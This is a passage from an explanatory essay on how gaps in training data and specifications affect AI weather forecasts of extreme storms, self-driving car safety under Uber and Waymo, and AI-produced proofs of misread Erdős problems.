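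In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. For each version of the training data, Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Lee by running each of the five copies of the model from 51 slightly different starting states. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5 pressures. All the forecasts from models trained without them began by weakening the storm, and none fell below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster relying on these models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

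This failure did not show up in the usual scores. All three versions did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones, which depend mainly on large-scale winds. A global average can miss such an error because strong cyclones cover so little of the map. In a hypothetical case where they covered 0.1% of it and a model's squared error there was ten times as large as elsewhere, the global average would rise by only 0.9%.

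Sun and colleagues also trained models on data that left out strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they did about as well as the models trained on the full data on 3 of the 13 test storms and worse on the rest. Some of what the models learned about strong cyclones in one basin therefore carried over to another.

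However, the storms had to be of a similar kind. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. Those storms didn't help, probably because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from heat released by condensing water. A designer who checked only whether the training data covered low pressures would have missed the gap.

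A popular suggestion for such cases is to build physical laws into the model. Sun and colleagues checked whether forecasts obeyed one such law, the balance between wind and pressure around a cyclone. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from models trained on the full dataset broke it about as badly as forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones. Breaking this law probably wasn't what stopped the models trained without strong cyclones from forecasting them, so enforcing it might not help.

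The experiment is strong evidence about FourCastNet because it changed little besides the training data. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave similarly but didn't test them because of the computation required. FourCastNet needs relatively little, yet each of the 25 copies took about a week to train on four processors. Training with a probabilistic score might widen the range of forecasts, but it wouldn't add examples of strong cyclones to the training data.

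### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, according to ERA5. The previous maximum there was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS had not trained on a local storm that heavy, but five days ahead they both forecast more than 50 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that their training data included storms of the same type that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

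To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the researchers fine-tuned it on altered data. They capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the Dubai records unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm but still got the wind pattern right. Across 72 other test dates in 2024, the global scores hardly changed.

The result shows that what GraphCast learns about rain elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai. The evidence that GraphCast needed the other storms is weaker than the evidence from the cyclone experiment, because capping the rain both removes examples of heavy rain and adds false ones, from which a model can learn that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. Training GraphCast from scratch without those storms would be a cleaner test, but it would take much more computation.

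GraphCast sometimes underpredicted heavy rain even when its training data included a stronger storm. Sun and colleagues looked at five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. The training data included one with 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Rarity may explain part of the shortfall and blurring another part. FuXi, an AI model with more severe blurring, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Dubai rainstorms were equally rare in its training data for both forecasts, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

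### Record heat, cold and wind

The cyclone and Dubai studies examined a few storms in detail. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared models on thousands of local records. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land point outside Antarctica, then looked for later values beyond these limits. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), counts 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

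Across all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most forecast lengths. A third AI model, Pangu-Weather, did not, but all three were more accurate than HRES on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data.

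Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that the three AI models were trained to forecast an average, whereas HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather. In their view, comparing the two mistakes a difference in the kind of forecast for a difference in quality. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that even a perfect forecast of the average will look too mild if researchers select the cases that turned out extreme.

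Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 °C. The best forecast of the average is 40 °C. On the days that break the record, the temperature is 41 or 42 °C, so this forecast is 1.5 degrees too low on average. On the days that break it by more than one degree, it is 2 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecaster knows the exact probabilities, so growing errors alone don't prove that a model has a cap.

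But this argument doesn't explain why HRES did better. A forecaster who picked one of the five temperatures at random would also average 40 °C and be too low by the same 1.5 and 2 degrees on average. Something else must have helped HRES, such as better information about the records, a tendency to forecast extremes more often, or the data used as the truth.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the results for heat and cold records depended on the data used to check the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues had mostly followed the usual practice of checking AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. In two-day forecasts for 2020, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on these records when all the forecasts were checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were checked against the operational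 analysis. HRES was more accurate on the strength of record winds whichever data they used, so the original finding holds up better for wind than for temperature.

Both papers also tested AI ensembles, which Zhang and colleagues had expected to have similar trouble with records. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the forecast length, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The gap was much smaller when the forecasts were checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of those records entirely, and the physics-based one missed 62% to 63%.

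Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year with a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat. They scored 55% to 62% better on heat far beyond the record, but only 28 such cases occurred. Most of this gain came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on ordinary CRPS. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but 28 cases are too few to show which ensemble is better at forecasting the worst heat. The results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

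The data used as ground truth are less reliable for record-breaking weather than for ordinary weather. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-heat cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The daily check that makes forecasting so suitable for machine learning is therefore least reliable for the rarest weather. This makes station readings more important, although they are less complete.

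Together, the replies refute the claim that AI models in general can't forecast record heat, but not the cyclone experiment, because a local record can still resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. For example, a temperature that London has never reached may be normal for a summer afternoon in Madrid.

### Adding storms to the data

Newer models have improved cyclone forecasts by adding data about storms. ERA5 underestimates the intensity of strong cyclones because its grid is too coarse to capture the strongest winds near the centre. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have the same fault. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on an expert-compiled database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database is about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of weather maps.

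For cyclones in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its three-day wind-speed forecasts were 3.75 knots (about 2 m/s) more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model with a much finer grid. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which tested three other probabilistic models on 178 cyclones, found that the two operational ones outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than across the world as a whole. These results show that AI models can forecast strong cyclones when their training data include such storms, but not how well they would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

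Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest supplementing the training data with strong storms simulated by physics-based models. Giving rare storms more weight in the loss can't help if the data contains none. The simulated storms would have to fit realistically into maps of the surrounding weather, and somebody would first have to notice that the archive lacks such storms. Physics-based models also remain useful in daily forecasting. When Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of models that American hurricane forecasters consult, the error in storm position fell by about 28% and the error in wind speed by about 6%. For wind speed several days ahead, the existing average was more accurate than the AI model alone.

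## Self-driving cars: limits on where and when they drive

The developers of a self-driving car can limit where and when it drives, for example by keeping it off the road in a storm. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they design it for make up its operational design domain, a term from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which reproduces SAE's definition, the limits can concern the environment, the area, the time of day, or the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road.

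Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The other drives only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

SAE also sorts automated vehicles into levels. At Level 2, a person must watch the road all the time. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only within its domain. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, and none exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.)

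Each limit makes the driving problem smaller. The software doesn't have to work out the lanes and signals from scratch on streets that engineers have already mapped. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. A car that never drives in snow doesn't have to find lane markings hidden under snow.

Under the guidance in the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers must also show that the car drives safely within its operating limits and detects when it is outside them. The car must then hand control to a human driver or reach a state of minimum risk, for example by pulling over. Developers who can't show this may have to tighten the limits.

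Some of a domain's limits are easy to detect. Satellite positioning shows when a car is about to leave its map, and a clock shows when night is coming. But a car that must stay out of roadworks has to recognise them, and if its software is bad at that, the limit won't help much. Plenty can also happen within a domain's conditions. For example, a car restricted to sunny city streets at 25 mph will still encounter people who cross the road anywhere.

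### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's software was driving the modified Volvo around an established test route, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over if necessary.

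The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software made of her after that.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between along the next lane and stationary |
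| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. Every time the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object that wasn't moving. When a class lasted long enough for the software to estimate her movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, even though a straight line through her successive positions would have led across the road.

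The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The stated problem therefore included only pedestrians who crossed where they were supposed to.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car from that speed in about 28 metres. The car had about 110 metres to stop when its software first detected Herzberg, about 50 metres when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and about 23 metres when it finally predicted a collision. By then the car could not stop in time, but full braking could have cut the speed at impact to below 20 mph.

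The car didn't brake hard even then, because of decisions Uber had made. Its engineers were worried about false alarms, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, to confirm the hazard or let the operator react. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software was designed to give a warning and slow the car gently. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's software was driving. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

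This left the operator to guard against whatever the software couldn't handle. According to NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes and was looking down towards a mobile phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors.

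The missing category of pedestrian was not, then, the only cause of Herzberg's death. An attentive operator could probably have stopped in time, and perhaps a car with working emergency brakes could have too. But the operator's inattention doesn't excuse the software's failure, because the whole plan for unforeseen cases depended on a person staying alert through long stretches when nothing went wrong. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, since keeping an object's previous positions is not a difficult change, but it shows only that Uber could fix the omission once it knew about it.

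Tighter limits on the domain would not have helped much. The car was already on a known route, on a dry road, at an ordinary city speed. Uber would have had to exclude nearly every street to avoid people who cross between junctions.

### Waymo's crash rates

The best evidence that a restricted service can be safe comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its driverless cars carry passengers within set areas of American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in the five areas for which Waymo publishes comparisons: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles.

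| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the figures were 7 and 93. The smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions, where Waymo's cars had 48% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts, compared with 96% fewer at intersections.

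The human rates come from police records and traffic counts in the same areas. Waymo adjusts them to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

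Waymo calculates its own safety figures, which leaves them open to doubt, but it releases the data behind them and has published its method in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). IIHS's own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 is more convincing. IIHS reviewed the crash reports by hand and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes while driving themselves, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

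The two analyses agree less well city by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, but it had little data there. Both analyses could be right, because they count different crashes over different years, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts probably raises the crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco. The overall result seems solid, but the exact size of the benefit in any one city seems uncertain.

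ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* criticises the comparison with average human drivers, because they include people in old cars without modern safety technology. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly answers this. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

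Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to judge their death rate. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there are roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. A fleet with exactly the national death rate would have one death or none over that distance about 18% of the time by chance. This calculation is rough because city streets and rural highways have different death rates, but it explains why Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. Even the combined count may be slightly too low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

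The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. It also counts only crashes, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the rates in the table.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo designed its cars to stop for these buses, and also not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses.

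*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains how the requirement to stop for school buses came to conflict with the requirement to keep out of the way. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The requirement to keep out of the way had existed before the change without causing this problem. The specification had never made clear enough which requirement should take priority.

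Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour but no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. The company then issued a recall, which for a robotaxi company mostly means reporting a software update.

The update didn't end the problem. CBT News reports that the school district in Austin counted 19 illegal passes, including five in November and one on 1 December. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who helps the cars with confusing situations, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and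 the car drove past the bus.

This time the software behaved as designed and a person made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall, which is a reasonable comparison for judging risk. But the law doesn't excuse a driver for passing a school bus because others do it, and parents are unlikely to either.

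### Dark traffic lights and flooded roads

In December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stalled at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* says they stalled because they could not drive without working signals. Waymo said instead that its software already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm this. According to Waymo, the power cut produced more requests than the staff could answer quickly.

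If Waymo is right, its plan covered a dark traffic light but not hundreds of them at once. Suppose 500 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes half a minute to answer. Five assistants can handle the requests if they are spread evenly over the hour, but if all 500 arrive within ten minutes, answering them in that time takes 25 assistants. Remote help works well as a fallback when cars need it one at a time, but a power cut makes many cars need it at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less checking.

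Flooding led to a different kind of repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. On faster roads, the software might only slow down for such water when it should stop.

Waymo narrowed the domain the same day. It used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when they might flood, while it worked on a permanent fix. A company can remove a road from a map in an afternoon, which is probably the clearest practical advantage of a restricted service. The school-bus repair took weeks because engineers had to find a fault and test new software.

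Passengers lose the service when these limits apply. SFist (2026) reports that in May 2026, about two weeks after the flood recall, Waymo suspended all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after its cars again drove into flooded areas. A limit that depends on weather forecasts may also take effect too late, or cover a whole city when only a few streets are flooded.

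### Closed freeway lanes

Adding freeways widened the range of conditions Waymo's cars had to handle and led to the company's most persistent problem of 2026. Freeways are still simpler than city streets in some ways, as they have no pedestrians, intersections or school buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on two days in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into roadworks. The roadworks had been planned, so Waymo could have known about them without relying on the cars to read the signs. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Some had failed to recognise the roadworks, or had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the roadworks.

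Waymo took its cars off freeways and updated the software to recognise roadworks better, give them a higher priority and slow down when in doubt. Freeway rides began to return on 25 June. But by November, three cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions near the roadworks.

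Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had offered in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 20 November it announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, and the number of cars was 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November Waymo still had no final fix for the freeway problem (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*), and its cars were staying off freeways.

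Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as happened in Tempe, but Waymo's had provided for school buses, floodwater and roadworks. Waymo's designers often made mistakes in ranking two sensible requirements, or in deciding what the car should do after it noticed the hazard. Such gaps are harder to find by listing situations in advance, because the number of pairs of requirements grows much faster than the list. Ten requirements make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs never conflict, but somebody has to find the ones that do, and Waymo found several on public roads.

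### Training for every road

Tesla is the best-known company with the opposite strategy. It sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which owners can use on most roads, and trains the system on video from customers' cars. The cars steer by cameras, without the laser sensors and detailed maps that Waymo relies on. The system is Level 2, so the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

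Its defenders have a good argument about rare events, which are also hard for weather models to learn from a limited archive. If an odd arrangement of cones appears once every 10 million miles, a fleet that has driven 50 million miles has encountered it about five times. Customers' cars that have driven 5 billion miles have encountered it about 500 times, in different places and light, which is a much better basis for learning what to do. Defenders can also cite Waymo's recalls as evidence that restricted cars still encounter situations nobody planned for. They think it is better to build a system that copes with unfamiliar roads from the start than to add cities and exceptions one by one. Cameras are also cheap, so the cars could spread faster, which would save more lives if they were safer than human drivers.

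Data from a large fleet helps with rare situations, but it helps less with situations in which most people do the wrong thing, because it doesn't establish what the right behaviour is. Five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin had human drivers. A system that learned to imitate ordinary drivers at that spot would learn to pass the bus, unless somebody thought of school buses first and removed those examples or penalised the behaviour.

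This strategy's record is hard to judge. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports that cars using the system had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights. These reports show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Tesla publishes crash figures for the supervised system, but they measure the software and an attentive owner together. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, which is roughly what went wrong in Tempe.

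Driverless miles would allow a fairer comparison, but IIHS found that only Waymo publishes them, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their driverless cars crash. Tesla's software may have been meant for every road, but when the company started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and stopped relying on the owner, it still limited the cars to part of the city and put an employee in the passenger seat.

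Even with complete figures, a comparison between Waymo and Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of the limits, because the two companies' cars also differ in sensors, maps, software and remote support. Waymo might do well mainly because it has laser sensors or tests more carefully, and it might do almost as well on unmapped roads. Nobody has published a test of the same system with and without its limits.

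The closest available evidence on the effect of these limits comes from Waymo's expansion. An earlier version of Waymo's figures covers 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. Subtracting it from the current version leaves about 100 million miles, with roughly 0.6 injury crashes per million, slightly fewer than before. So the cars didn't become more dangerous on city streets as Waymo added many more miles and Atlanta. Freeways were a bigger change, and there Waymo, using much the same technology, ran into a problem that it failed to fix in two attempts. This is some evidence that the limits had improved safety, but without crash rates for freeways it's impossible to say by how much.

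Waymo could run a better test by using one version of its software with safety drivers, both inside its usual areas and on similar streets elsewhere, and counting how often the drivers had to step in. It would need a great many miles to learn anything about serious crashes, and the drivers would have to keep watching the road.

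## Mathematics: correct proofs of the wrong statement

Of the eight cases, mathematics comes closest to a complete specification. A theorem about whole numbers has no unplanned cases, whereas a self-driving car can meet a road that nobody planned for. Mathematicians can write the theorem in a proof language such as Lean, which gives every symbol one exact meaning, and a program can check every step of the proof. The score is whether the program accepts the proof.

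A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. The statement is the claim to be proved, for example that n + 0 = n for every whole number n. The proof is a chain of steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. An author who has no proof yet writes "sorry" in its place. An AI system then tries to replace "sorry" with a proof, and it can guess freely because the kernel rejects wrong guesses.

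By December 2026 this arrangement had helped AI systems settle some very hard questions. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and in September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. In November the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed two more results on fluids and one on the best-known problem about prime numbers. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 research problems solved during 2026 and found that an AI system was credited with the key mathematics for 55 of them. The 110 are not a random sample, because some came from lists of AI-produced solutions.

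The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a Lean translation can have a valid proof and still differ in meaning from the original problem.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, some of them ambiguously worded. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom also worked out the most sensible version of each ambiguous problem.

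In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems that the site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the results. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean. Its built-in checker, which also works in prose, picked out 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians then graded these and marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, which left 200.

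| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

A Lean proof would have exposed the 137 flawed answers and settled one dispute among the graders. Five mathematicians read the first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted a step presented as standard, the fifth thought it needed a proof, and they never agreed. But a formal proof would not have helped with the 50 answers in the middle row, which make up 79% of the 63 correct answers, because their reasoning was sound.

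That share is much higher than the share of faulty questions on the list, since the 50 cases are only about 7% of the 700 problems. A misreading or a missing condition often makes a problem much easier, so a system that tries everything on a list will solve most of the faulty problems and few of the others. Many of a capable solver's first successes on a long list of hard problems are therefore likely to be solutions to faulty ones.

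Most of the 50 cases came from misread conventions. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. Aletheia misread "convolution", for example, which is a way of combining two functions f and g of the positive whole numbers. In the additive version, the value at n is the sum of f(a) × g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n. In the Dirichlet version, the sum runs over all pairs with a × b = n. If both functions always equal 1, the additive version gives 5 at n = 6 (from 1 + 5, 2 + 4, 3 + 3, 4 + 2 and 5 + 1), while the Dirichlet version gives 4 (from 1 × 6, 2 × 3, 3 × 2 and 6 × 1). Both readings are legitimate, and a question that is hard under one may be easy under the other.

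This omission would have been easy to repair, since somebody had already written the conventions down. Other cases were harder because something was missing from the website or from Erdős's own papers. The longest and most arduous step was finding out whether each correct answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had published it before. Feng and colleagues had expected checking proofs to be the main work. Nine of the 13 good answers turned out to have earlier solutions, which left four that seemed new, down from nine at one stage.

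### Problem 75 and a missing condition

Problem 75 is about graphs, which are collections of points with links between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two linked points share a colour. The problem is to find an infinite graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers. Every finite piece of the graph must still contain a large set of points with no links between them.

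Aletheia found a correct answer by applying a theorem from 2020. Another of the team's models answered a stronger version, in which any n points must include at least a fixed fraction of n with no links between them. In its construction, each point of the graph is a pair (x, y) of elements of an ordered set D, with x before y, and two points are linked if they have the form (x, y) and (y, z).

Any n of these points include at least n/4 with no links between them. To prove this, suppose we toss a fair coin for each element of D that appears in them, and keep the pair (x, y) if x comes up heads and y comes up tails. Each pair has a one-in-four chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and some outcome of the tosses must keep at least that many. Two kept pairs can't be linked, because the element they share would have to be both heads and tails.

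To force the graph to need ℵ₁ colours, the model used a set D with more than ℵ₁ elements, so the graph has more than ℵ₁ points. The published problem allowed this, but Feng and colleagues learned from outside experts that Erdős had meant a graph with exactly ℵ₁ points. Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out that condition, though he had included it in two other papers.

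In some of the 50 cases, the answer was suspiciously short. This one was a real piece of mathematics, difficult enough not to look suspicious, so somebody had to know the history of the problem to find the error.

### Problem 728 and a missing upper bound

Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. It concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the goal is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! with no remainder.

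With a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2. The product 7! × 5! = 604,800 divides 10! × 2! = 7,257,600 exactly 12 times. If a is 8 instead, the gap is 3 and the result is 4.5, so the division is not exact.

The first Lean version followed the published wording. It asked whether, for any positive constants ε and C, there are numbers a and b, both larger than εn, with

a + b − n > C log n

For any ε below 1, this has a trivial solution from which we learn nothing about factorials. Let a = b = n. Then a! × b! and n! × (a + b − n)! both equal n! × n!, so the division always works. The gap is n, which exceeds C log n for any C once n is large enough.

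The repair was to add an upper bound, so that the gap has to satisfy

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n

for infinitely many n. Setting a = n no longer works, because the gap then equals b. Since b has to be larger than εn, the gap exceeds C₂ log n once n is large.

Sothanaphan (2026) recounts the solution in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, had translated it into Lean. But the problem's wording on the website was vague, and the proof settled only one reading of it. People on the site's forum discussed what Erdős had probably wanted and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had agreed on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced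 a Lean proof of that version. Sothanaphan describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI on its own.

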